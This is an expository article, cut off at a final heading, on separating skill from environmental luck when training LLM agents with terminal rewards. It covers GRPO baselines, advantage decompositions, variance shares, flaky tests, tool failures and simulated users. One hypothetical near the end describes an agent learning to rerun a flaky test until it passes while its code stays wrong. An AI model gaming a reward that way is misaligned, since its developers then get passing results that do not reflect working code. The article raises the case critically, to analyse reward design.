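# Separating Skill from Luck When AI Agents Are Trained in Unpredictable Environments

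## How an agent learns from one reward at the end of a task

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes the actions that led up to a high score more probable. Developers now use it to train *agents*, which are language models that work on a task by calling tools, reading the results and acting again. A coding agent might fix a bug, and a web agent might find and order a product. Much of this training relies on a single score at the end of the task, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. That score depends on what the agent did, but also on things it did not control, such as a server that timed out or a web page that changed between two attempts. Separating the agent's skill from its luck is a statistical problem that starts with how the training procedure calculates a change in the model from the final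 score.

### One attempt at a task

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fairly typical coding agent. It starts with a written bug report and a copy of the software in an isolated environment. It can list, search and print files with shell commands, replace a range of lines in a file, and submit. Submitting ends the attempt, and a test suite then runs on the resulting code. The agent's only reward is this *terminal reward*, which is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it does not.

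Suppose an agent is asked to fix a date parser that rejects 29 February. The agent searches for the parser, opens the file, edits two lines, runs some tests, sees a failure, edits again and submits. The record of its actions and the tool outputs is a *trajectory*, or rollout, written $\tau$, and its reward is $R(\tau)$. The tests that the agent runs may differ from those that determine the reward. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a training run in which the agent never sees the tests that grade the requested change.

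The *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, is the model's probability distribution over its next action, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. An action is a piece of text, which the model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The *state*, $s_t$, is the history so far plus everything else that affects what can happen next, including the files and running processes in the environment. The agent sees only the history, so two attempts can look identical to it even if a server it is about to use has failed in one of them.

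The *value* of a state, $V(s)$, is the average reward the current policy would earn if it carried on from there. If the agent fixes the date parser in one attempt out of four, the starting state has value 0.25. Perhaps half of all continuations succeed once it has found the faulty function, and then the value has risen to 0.5. The *advantage* of an action measures it against the policy's average from the same state. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it as

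$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An edit that lifts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 has an advantage of 0.3. Nobody gets to observe these quantities, though. One attempt yields one reward, and training has to estimate everything else.

### From the reward to a change in the weights

The basic rule is the policy-gradient update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 under the name REINFORCE:

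$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\bigl(R(\tau)-b\bigr)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that increases the probability of action $a_t$ fastest. The sum adds up these directions for all the actions in the trajectory. The bracket contains the reward minus a *baseline* $b$, which represents the reward one would have expected anyway. The update makes the actions in the trajectory more probable if the bracket is positive and less probable if it is negative. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

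The environment appears nowhere in that sum, and the reason is worth spelling out. The probability of a trajectory multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the environment's probability for each result. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

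The environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so the right-hand sum is zero, and nobody has to model how a compiler or a website behaves. In practice, the training code leaves the text that tools return out of the calculation. But the environment still affects $R(\tau)$, which multiplies every remaining term.

The baseline looks like an arbitrary addition, but it does not change the update on average. The gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ is the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ divided by $\pi_\theta$, and averaging over the actions multiplies by $\pi_\theta$ again, so the division cancels. For any $b$ that does not depend on the action, this leaves

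$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]=b\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

$$=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline can depend on the task or the state. Han and Hu note that it can even be random, as long as it is independent of the model's response once the task is fixed.

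*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes through the same proof line by line and concludes that a baseline changes the noise in the update but not its goal. The change in noise can be large. Suppose an agent solves a task nine times in ten. Without a baseline, each success makes its actions more likely with weight 1, and failures contribute nothing. With $b=0.9$, successes get a weight of 0.1 and failures get −0.9. The average squared weight falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and each failure, which carries more information than a success, now has nine times as large a weight.

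### Scoring attempts against each other

The value of the state would be a good baseline, but it has to be estimated. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) pointed out that this network is typically about as large as the policy, and that learning to predict accurately at every token is hard when the reward arrives only at the last one. It proposed *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) instead, which samples $G$ attempts at the same task and uses their average reward $\bar R$ as the baseline. Attempt $i$ then gets the advantage $R_i-\bar R$.

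There is a small wrinkle. The group average contains $R_i$, so it is not independent of the actions in attempt $i$, and the two-line proof does not cover it. The *leave-one-out* baseline avoids this by averaging only the other attempts:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this estimator, which Kool and colleagues had proposed in 2019, to the training of language models on human preferences. The difference from the group mean turns out to be harmless. Since $\bar R=\bigl(R_i+(G-1)b_i\bigr)/G$,

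$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

The two advantages differ by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, and the learning rate can absorb it.

*DeepSeekMath* also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this standard deviation as $\sqrt{(k/G)(1-k/G)}$ for $k$ successes among $G$ binary rewards. It is largest when half the attempts succeed and shrinks as the group gets closer to all succeeding or all failing. Dividing by it therefore enlarges the updates from lopsided groups, about threefold when one attempt in eight differs from the rest. Sakib (2026) points out in *Luck Is Not Skill* that the divisor also depends on all the rewards, including $R_i$, so the update is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. Mehta and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, but Dong, Zhao and colleagues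 (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, leave it out when training Xiaomi's MiMo models.

If the agent tries the date-parser task eight times and passes twice, the group's rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433.

| | Each of the 2 passing attempts | Each of the 6 failing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
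| Reward minus leave-one-out baseline | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| Reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Every token that the agent wrote in a passing attempt receives the same advantage of +0.75, whether it belongs to the edit that fixed the parser or to a pointless directory listing ten steps earlier. The group mean estimates only the value of the starting state, not the values of the states in between. An agent's attempt can also be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering setup in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) observes that a shared advantage can reinforce mistakes in successful attempts and penalise useful steps in failed ones.

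A group also provides no information if all eight attempts fail or all pass, because every advantage is then zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this happens with probability $q^8+(1-q)^8$, which Mehta and colleagues put at 43% for $q=0.1$ and 66% for $q=0.05$. To reduce this problem, they give partial credit. The reward is the fraction of requested checks that the code passes, and it drops to zero if the agent breaks behaviour that worked before. Dong and colleagues keep the binary reward and train only on groups with mixed results.

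### Two sources of randomness

Eight attempts by the same model at the same task can end differently for two reasons. The first is *policy randomness*. The model samples its tokens, so in one attempt it searches for "leap year" and in another it opens the test file. The second is *environment randomness*, which is everything that varies between attempts for reasons other than the model's sampling, such as a tool call that fails, a test whose result depends on timing, or a simulated user who answers differently.

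When a language model only writes text, the environment adds no randomness before grading. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the next state is just the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the policy. GRPO was developed in that setting, to train models to answer mathematics questions. An agent's next state, however, depends on what a tool returns, and the same command can return different results.

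Sakib gives the two sources of randomness separate symbols. The *schedule* $\omega$ fixes the environment's random events, such as which tool calls fail and whether the grader makes an error, and $\xi$ stands for the policy's own sampling. The reward $R(\omega,\xi)$ depends on both. The two draws are independent, but their effects are not simply additive. For example, a timeout may ruin an attempt if the agent gives up but do no harm if it retries.

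Rerunning an agent does not show which source caused the result, because both draws change at once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, in 60,000 trajectories of coding agents, repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. The share of tasks solved in a single run had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0, where the model is supposed to always pick its most probable token. Switching off sampling therefore does not make attempts repeatable, and the spread alone cannot be attributed to either skill or luck.

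### Why luck does not average out in time

On average, luck that the agent does not influence leaves the direction of the update unchanged. If a disturbance $e$ is added to the reward and is independent of the agent's actions, it enters the formula in the same place as $b$, so the proof for baselines also shows that its expected contribution is zero. Errors in binary grades do depend on the agent's actions, because a grader that wrongly fails correct work affects only correct attempts. Sakib shows that if the grader does this at a fixed rate $q$, the expected update without the division by the standard deviation is multiplied by $1-q$ and keeps its direction.

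These statements describe averages over unlimited attempts. The error in an average of $n$ independent attempts shrinks only with $\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. In the date-parser example, the true success rate is 0.25, and the mean of eight attempts has a standard error of about 0.15, more than half the quantity it estimates. The effects of rare faults are even more uneven. A tool failure that affects one attempt in ten on average will affect none of a group of eight 43% of the time and two or more 19% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify the effect of a single accident. In Sakib's example, the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct attempts, and that attempt receives −2.47 while the others receive +0.35 each.

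Agent training cannot easily average out luck by sampling more attempts, because each attempt can be very long. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, each capped at 1,024 tokens. Dong and colleagues sample 16 attempts per task, and Golubev and colleagues sample 10. Mehta and colleagues sample eight and go through their 1,700 tasks about once, so a typical task gets eight attempts in the whole run, each of which can fill a context window of 262,144 tokens. Golubev and colleagues list the computation that attempts require among the main difficulties, together with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on unchanged code.

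The count per task somewhat overstates the problem. All tasks train the same weights, so the effects of luck on different tasks partly cancel, at least for habits the tasks share, such as running the tests before submitting. Habits specific to one repository are learned from only that task's eight attempts. Noise in general may also be less of a concern. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that a pretrained model starts out good enough that noisy updates rarely destabilize its training, and in their experiments the estimator with the least bias and the most variance produced the highest reward. But they trained on single responses, in what they considered a stable environment. They wrote that in a highly random environment, accepting some bias to reduce the variance is worthwhile.

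## What skill and luck mean in an agent's result

A training procedure can't discount luck until someone defines it. Luck is easy to identify in a lottery. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) imagine two people who each buy a ticket and pick their favourite numbers, and one of them wins. The winner's choice led to the prize, but it was no better than the loser's, because every set of numbers has the same expected payout. The difference in their results came entirely from the draw. Skill and luck are harder to separate in an agent's task, because the agent's choices may alternate with chance events in the environment for dozens of steps before the only reward arrives.

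Researchers define skill and luck in two ways. One splits the result of a single attempt into parts, and the other splits the variance of the reward across many attempts.

### Splitting a single result

Pan and Schölkopf treat the environment's randomness as the moves of a second player, *nature*. The agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and nature then draws the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the environment's probabilities for that state and action. Nature has no aims and does not learn. Treating a timeout as one of nature's moves lets us measure how much it changed the expected reward, just as we would for an edit by the agent.

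For the agent's move, the answer is the advantage, $A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, had already argued that the advantage can be read as the causal effect of an action on the return. For nature's move, the corresponding quantity is

$$B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t).$$

With a single reward at the end, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the average of $V(s_{t+1})$ over all the moves nature could make, so $B$ is nature's advantage. Adding the two terms for one step gives $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. In the sum over a whole attempt, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain. The value of a finished and graded attempt is its reward, so

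$$R=\underbrace{V(s_0)}_{\text{starting value}}+\underbrace{\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\sum_t B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})}_{\text{luck}}.$$

Pan and Schölkopf's version also allows rewards along the way and gives later ones less weight, but the cancellation works the same way. The equation is exact for every attempt, whichever policy produced it, as long as $V$, $A$ and $B$ all refer to the same policy.

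In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible result. The average over nature's moves then covers a single state, so $Q(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})$ and $B$ is zero at every step. All the variation between attempts comes from the agent's choices.

"Skill" here measures how an agent's actions compare with its own usual behavior, because the advantages average to zero over the policy's actions in every state. An agent that always takes the right action has an advantage of zero at every step, and all its ability is reflected in the starting value. A weak agent can have a large positive skill term in an episode where it acts better than usual. This is an odd use of the word, but it suits training, which relies on identifying the actions that were better than usual.

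Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006) subtracted the effects of chance to judge poker players before the idea was used in training. In *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, they replaced the effect of each card dealt with the average effect of dealing a card at that point. In 70,000 hands that a program played against itself, this cut the standard deviation of the result from 4.9 to 2.1 small bets per hand, so an evaluator would need less than a fifth as many hands for the same precision. The correction introduces no bias even if the estimated values are wrong, because it averages to zero under the known probabilities of the cards. This guarantee doesn't carry over to an environment such as a web server, where nobody knows the probabilities of the chance events.

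### An agent, a service and two methods

Suppose an agent chooses between a careful and a hasty method with probability 0.5 each. It then calls a service, which is up with probability 0.8. The careful method always succeeds if the service is up and succeeds with probability 0.5 if the service is down. The hasty method succeeds with probability 0.75 if the service is up and never if it is down. Nothing else in the environment is random, so once the service has responded or failed to respond, any remaining randomness in the result comes from the agent's own sampling.

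The careful method succeeds with probability $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.5=0.9$ and the hasty one with probability $0.8\times0.75=0.6$. The starting value is their average, 0.75, so choosing the careful method has an advantage of +0.15 and choosing the hasty one has an advantage of −0.15. There are six possible attempts. In each row of the table, the last three columns add up to the reward minus 0.75.

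| Method, service, result | Probability | Choice of method | Service | Agent's later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, up, success | 0.40 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Careful, down, success | 0.05 | +0.15 | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| Careful, down, failure | 0.05 | +0.15 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Hasty, up, success | 0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.25 |
| Hasty, up, failure | 0.10 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.75 |
| Hasty, down, failure | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 | 0 |

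Take the careful attempt that succeeds although the service is down. The choice of method raises the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.90, the outage lowers it to 0.50, and the agent's later actions bring it to 1:

$$0.75+0.15-0.40+0.50=1.$$

With a baseline equal to the starting value, every action here would get +0.25. So would every action in a hasty success, including the choice of the worse method.

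Which terms count as luck depends partly on which action one is judging. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when one assigns credit to an action, the agent's own later actions are effectively chance. If one is judging the choice of method, only the +0.15 is due to that choice, and the −0.40 and the +0.50 both came from later events.

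The advantage of +0.15 is an average over both states of the service. This seems to be the right measure for deciding what to do next time, because the agent could not know about the outage when it chose. One might still object that +0.15 is too little for this attempt, since the service was down and the careful method had a 0.5 chance of success, while the hasty one would have had none. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) criticise advantages on this ground in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, because they do not capture what would have happened in a specific attempt. Comparing the methods within specific attempts may also estimate the average with less noise.

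### Estimating the two terms

In the example the values follow from simple arithmetic, but in practice someone has to learn them from data. Pan and Schölkopf do this with a regression, which they call *off-policy direct advantage estimation*. "Off-policy" means that the attempts may come from a different policy than the one under study, such as an older version of the agent. For a single terminal reward, the method looks for functions $\hat V$, $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ that minimise the average of

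$$\Bigl(R-\hat V(s_0)-\sum_t\hat A(s_t,a_t)-\sum_t\hat B(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr)^2$$

under two constraints. $\hat A$ must average to zero over the policy's actions in each state, and $\hat B$ must average to zero over nature's moves after each action. Without the constraints, the regression could shift credit freely between the agent and nature and still fit the rewards. With them, the true functions are the only solution, provided that the data cover every possible transition.

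The constraint on $\hat A$ is easy to satisfy because the policy's probabilities are available. The constraint on $\hat B$ requires the environment's probabilities, which are unavailable. Pan and Schölkopf therefore trained a second network to sort transitions into 16 types, which stand in for nature's moves, and to predict how likely each type is after a given action.

Pan and Schölkopf tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 training runs per setting. When the method used 32-step stretches of play, including the luck term raised the average score in the three random games, from 822 to 1,225 in Seaquest, from 215 to 269 in Asterix and from 58.8 to 62.9 in Freeway. It made no clear difference in Breakout, where moves have fixed results, but it did help in Space Invaders, which is also deterministic. They suggest this is probably because the agent does not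 see the whole state of Space Invaders, so some of what happens looks random to it. Training time rose from about 2 hours to about 15, mostly because of the network that models transitions.

The Space Invaders result is relevant to language-model agents, which never see the full state of their environment. A later paper, *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026), replaced the state with the history of what the agent has seen and done. Nature's move is then the next observation and reward, and the luck term measures how much they change the expected reward. This includes surprises about events long past, such as a server that crashed before the attempt began. The paper also reduced the computation the transition model needs and tested the method on 47 Atari games, where setting the luck term to zero lowered the aggregate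 score from 2.79 to 1.75.

*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) gives a statistical reason to expect a benefit. It shows that direct advantage estimation acts as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts to reduce noise. With large samples, direct advantage estimation has a tighter variance bound than temporal-difference learning, the standard method of updating each value estimate from the next one. But the experiments concern video games with a handful of actions. Sixteen types of transition may be enough for Seaquest, but an agent's tools return pages of text, and it is far from obvious that a small set of types would capture the differences that matter.

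### Splitting the variance

The second definition does not need a value for every state. It takes one task and one policy and asks how much of the variation in reward the environment explains. With $\omega$ for the environment's schedule and $\xi$ for the policy's sampling, as before, the law of total variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(R)=\operatorname{Var}_{\omega}\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[R\mid\omega]\bigr)+\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{\xi}(R\mid\omega)\bigr].$$

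The first term is the variance, across schedules, of the agent's average reward over many attempts under each schedule. The second term is the variation among attempts under the same schedule. Sakib defines the *luck share* $\lambda$ as the first term divided by the total variance. It is also the correlation between the rewards of two attempts under the same schedule with independently sampled actions.

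In the service example, the schedule is simply whether the service is up. The average reward is 0.875 if it is up and 0.25 if it is down, so the environment explains

$$0.8\,(0.875-0.75)^2+0.2\,(0.25-0.75)^2=0.0625.$$

A reward that is 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0 has a total variance of $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$. Luck accounts for one third of this variance, or 0.0625, and the rest accounts for the remaining 0.125.

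Sakib warns against calling the other two thirds skill, because the remainder also contains the *interaction* between policy and environment, meaning effects that neither has alone. The example is small enough to separate skill from interaction. If we hold the agent's draws fixed and average over the service, the agent's draws alone explain 0.0875 of the variance. The last 0.0375 is interaction. For instance, some hasty attempts would go well if the service were up and fail if it were down, so neither the agent's draws nor the service alone decides their result. If we add the interaction to the environment's part, the environment is involved in 0.1 of the 0.1875, or 53% of the variance. The luck share of 33% counts only the environment's average effect.

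*Variance decompositions for extensive-form games* (Cloud and Laber, 2020) applied the same split to 150,000 hands of poker against the program DeepStack, with the deck as nature. For most players, the cards alone explained between 0% and 2% of the variance in winnings per hand. The same cards can win or lose a large pot depending on how both players bet, so nearly all the deck's influence comes through its interaction with their actions, which is part of the remainder. The small percentage therefore doesn't mean that luck hardly matters in a hand of poker.

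The luck share depends on the agent's policy as well as the task. If the agent learned to choose the careful method every time, its success rate would rise from 0.75 to 0.9, and the variance explained by the service would fall from 0.0625 to 0.04. But the total variance would fall by a larger proportion, to 0.09, so the luck share would rise from 33% to 44%. The luck share can therefore rise because the agent improves, and Sakib's measured shares did rise during training.

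### Hard cases

*Recovering from a fault.* In the careful success above, the decomposition assigns −0.40 to the outage and +0.50 to the recovery. The recovery gets credit only because it is unreliable. If the agent recovered every time, its expected reward would be the same before and after the outage, and both terms would be zero. Its luck share would also be zero, because the state of the service would no longer affect the reward. Under both definitions, a fault the agent always recovers from is not bad luck. The definitions differ when recovery is unreliable. The decomposition gives separate numbers to the fault and the response, whereas the luck share includes only the average damage, and the difference between attempts that recover and attempts that do not goes into the remainder.

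A risky method can succeed even when choosing it was a poor decision. A hasty success, for example, has −0.15 for the choice, +0.15 for the service and +0.25 for the later actions. Zinkevich and colleagues describe the opposite case, a poker hand in which Alice holds a pair of jacks and loses nine small bets to Bob, whose much weaker cards improve with the next three dealt. They conclude that Alice outplayed Bob. Risk itself does not count against an action. If two methods have the same average reward, the decomposition gives neither any credit, however widely one's results vary.

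The luck share does not measure whether a single decision was good, and it is a poor measure of risk. An agent that always chose the hasty method would have an environmental variance of 0.09, more than twice that of the always-careful agent. But its luck share would be lower, at 38% against 44%, because its own later actions add so much variance.

Suppose an agent has to enter one of four port numbers and, with no information about which is correct, guesses at random. If the correct port is the same in every attempt, the environment adds no randomness, and the right guess has an advantage of +0.75 and zero luck by both definitions. This is the right result for training, because the same guess will work next time, even though it sounds wrong to credit the agent with skill. Someone who wants to know how good the agent is has reason to count the random guess as luck too. Burch, Schmid and colleagues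 (2016) did this for poker in *AIVAT*. Correcting results for the cards still leaves the luck in the actions a player draws from a randomised strategy, so they treated a player's known strategy as chance and corrected for both. This cut the number of hands needed by more than a factor of ten.

The environment might instead draw a new port for each attempt. If the state includes the hidden port, the right guess still has an advantage of +0.75, so training would reinforce a number that is no better than the others. The version based on histories avoids this because, given what the agent has seen, all four guesses have an expected reward of 0.25. The advantage is therefore zero, and the whole +0.75 is luck. The luck share, however, is zero, because an agent that guesses at random succeeds a quarter of the time whichever port the environment draws, so the averages do not differ between schedules.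 Cloud and Laber describe the same effect in rock-paper-scissors against a random opponent, where chance explains none of the variance even though the result feels like pure chance to the player. If the agent always entered the same port, its success rate would still be 25%, but its luck share would be 100%.

The disagreement has a single source, which we can see by also writing the decomposition in terms of variances. Each term averages to zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances sum to the variance of the reward.

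| Task | Variance from nature's terms | Luck share |
|---|---|---|
| Service example | 35% | 33% |
| Same port every time, random guess | 0% | 0% |
| New port every time, random guess | 100% | 0% |
| New port every time, same guess | 100% | 100% |

The decomposition credits an interaction between two moves to the later one. The agent guesses the port before learning whether it was right, so that interaction counts as luck. The luck share leaves every interaction in the remainder, whatever the order. The two figures are close in the service example because the largest interaction is between the service and the agent's later actions, which the decomposition credits to the agent.

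Suppose an agent can rerun a flaky test. Its code is wrong, but the test passes by accident in 20% of runs, and the agent gets the reward if its last run passes. After a first failure, it gives up or tries once more with equal probability. The starting value is 0.28. In an attempt that fails and then passes, the first failure contributes −0.18, the decision to rerun +0.10 and the accidental pass +0.80. Nature's terms make up 96% of the variance, and the luck share is 80%.

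Both figures are high, which seems right, but the decision to rerun still has a positive advantage, so training will reinforce it. An agent that has learned to rerun the test up to 20 times will get a pass in 99% of attempts. At that point, almost no variance is left for either definition to split into skill and luck, and nearly the whole reward is starting value, even though the code is as wrong as before. Both definitions treat skill as skill at obtaining the reward, so a low luck share is no evidence that the reward measures the right thing.

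## Where the randomness comes from and how large it is

The service in the worked example was either up or down, but an agent's real environment can vary in many more ways, and not all of them behave like independent coin flips. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a set of modified Atari games, distinguishes random events from *drift*, which is a change in the rules over time. One random event in its version of Breakout is a ball bouncing off a block without destroying it, which happens with probability 0.15. A search engine can have both, because it may fail on an occasional query and also rank pages differently in June than in March. If an agent's eight attempts at a task run at about the same time, random events can make the results differ, while slow drift affects all eight.

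### Tools and services

A tool call can fail even when the agent did nothing wrong. The request may time out, or the service may refuse it because too many requests arrived in the last minute (a *rate limit*). A stale or cut-off reply is harder to deal with because it looks like a normal one. If a file viewer returns only the first half of a file, the agent may conclude that the function it needs does not exist and write a duplicate.

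Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each call fails independently with probability 0.01, an attempt with 64 calls has a 47% chance of at least one failure. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) makes this point about agents that work through a web browser, where the usual faults are timeouts, slow page loads and intermittent server errors. A method that makes more calls is more likely to hit one of these faults, so it can score worse for reasons unrelated to the quality of its decisions.

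Failures of the surrounding infrastructure can be very common. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents solve through a command line. For one analysis, they removed the roughly 27% of trials that had ended in an infrastructure error, such as an interruption at the model provider, a failed login or a crashed container. This figure counts only faults outside the agent, but it comes from one team's setup, and other setups may have different rates.

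The effect of such faults depends on whether the affected attempts are discarded or counted as failures. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, did the opposite of Buchanan and colleagues and counted every timeout and unrecoverable error as a wrong answer, because a user would experience it that way. That is reasonable for an evaluation, but in training the same rule would give zero reward to everything the agent did before the fault, unless the developers discard the attempt.

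### Flaky tests

For a coding agent, the last source of randomness is the test suite, which runs after the agent has finished. A test may wait one second for a background job that usually takes half a second, and fail when the machine is busy. It may rely on a file that another test leaves behind, and fail when the tests run in a different order. Some tests download a package or look up a web address.

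Hash randomisation is a less obvious cause. Python turns strings into numbers, called hashes, to store them efficiently, and by default it does so differently each time it starts. A set of strings can therefore print in a different order from one run to the next. A test that compares the printed set with a fixed line of text will pass on some runs and fail on others, even though the code is the same.

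*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) measured how often this happens in tasks meant for training by running each candidate task's test suite three times on the reference solution, with different random seeds and shuffled test orders. The results differed between runs for 6.8% of tasks from SWE-Gym and 9.4% from SWE-rebench, two large collections of coding tasks. The main causes in SWE-Gym were set order, hash randomisation and time zones. No agent took part, so these percentages reflect only environment randomness. They may be too high for a pipeline that always runs its tests in the same order. But three runs also miss many rare failures, since a test that fails one time in twenty gives three identical results 86% of the time.

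A second measurement found far less randomness. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded code changes that a self-improving agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine had produced. Since the code stays fixed, only the grading can vary. They repeated 1,929 evaluations three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. Only two evaluations gave different verdicts across the three four-processor runs, and both were for the same task, one of 200. Cutting the processor time changed the majority verdict on only those two evaluations.

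The tasks probably explain much of the gap. Ding and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks professional developers had reviewed, and ran the tests without network access or shuffling. Even under controlled conditions, a few tests give inconsistent results. In another of the team's experiments, the reference solution to one Go task crashed in one of its three baseline runs.

Whether a test is flaky also depends on the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that a large earlier study had labelled flaky and reran them on different hardware. Only 62 of them changed their result, and 61 of the others gave the same result in all 100 runs. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), which ran each test 10,000 times per release, reports that a test's failure rate can shift with conditions. When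 it does, the test's runs are not independent, and ten repetitions in one afternoon may agree with each other more than with a run the following week.

### Live web pages

A web page can change between two attempts because a product sells out or an editor replaces a headline. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that the correct answer may change too, which leaves the answer key out of date. A website may also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block programs, and stop the agent before it starts the task.

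*PersonaTrail* (2026) tests web agents on live sites. Three repetitions with two models and four methods gave standard deviations of at most 1.4 percentage points. *PersonaTrail* attributes this variation mainly to the websites because the models ran at temperature 0. That conclusion is too strong, because coding agents at temperature 0 also differ from run to run. The 1.4 points combine variation from the websites and the models. They also describe an average over many tasks, which hides most of the variation on any single task.

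A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents that operate business software, and it restores the software to the same state before each run. On one task, three runs of the same model scored between 0.000 and 0.679. *SaaS-Bench* concludes that environment randomness cannot be the cause and attributes the spread to early choices that determine what the agent can do later. The agent's choices are the more likely explanation, but the environment is not quite ruled out, because loading times can differ even when the starting state is identical. The task was also hand-picked as a case study, so it is weak evidence of how much scores vary on a typical task.

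### Simulated users

Some agents have to talk to customers. Hiring people for thousands of training conversations would be slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer. The model receives a description of what the customer wants and writes the customer's messages. Because the model samples its words, the customer may give an order number at once in one attempt and leave it out in the next. For the agent, this is environment randomness, although it arises in the same way as policy randomness.

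Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent and the 165 tasks stayed the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customers. It did better when most general-purpose models played them, reaching 77.8% with the easiest model.

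Real customers seem to be harder to deal with than simulated ones. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote but 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote, and GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Simulators also tended to supply details before the agent asked. When Zhou and colleagues described these differences in GPT-5-mini's prompt, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

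Simulators also differ greatly from one another. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on a corrected successor of τ-bench, changing only the model behind the standard simulator, with five runs per task. In the retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 32.6% with Gemma-3-27B as the customer to 56.0% with Qwen3-32B. Which of these two was the easier customer depended on the type of task. In the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B produced the lowest success rate of the six models, 35.6%, while Gemma-3-27B gave 45.2%.

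These differences between average success rates isolate the effect of changing the customer, since the agent's own sampling largely averages out. They don't measure luck within a training run, because an agent trained with one simulator meets that simulator's habits in every attempt, which makes their effect a constant shift. Only the variation between conversations with that simulator makes one attempt luckier than another.

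### Memory, processors and time limits

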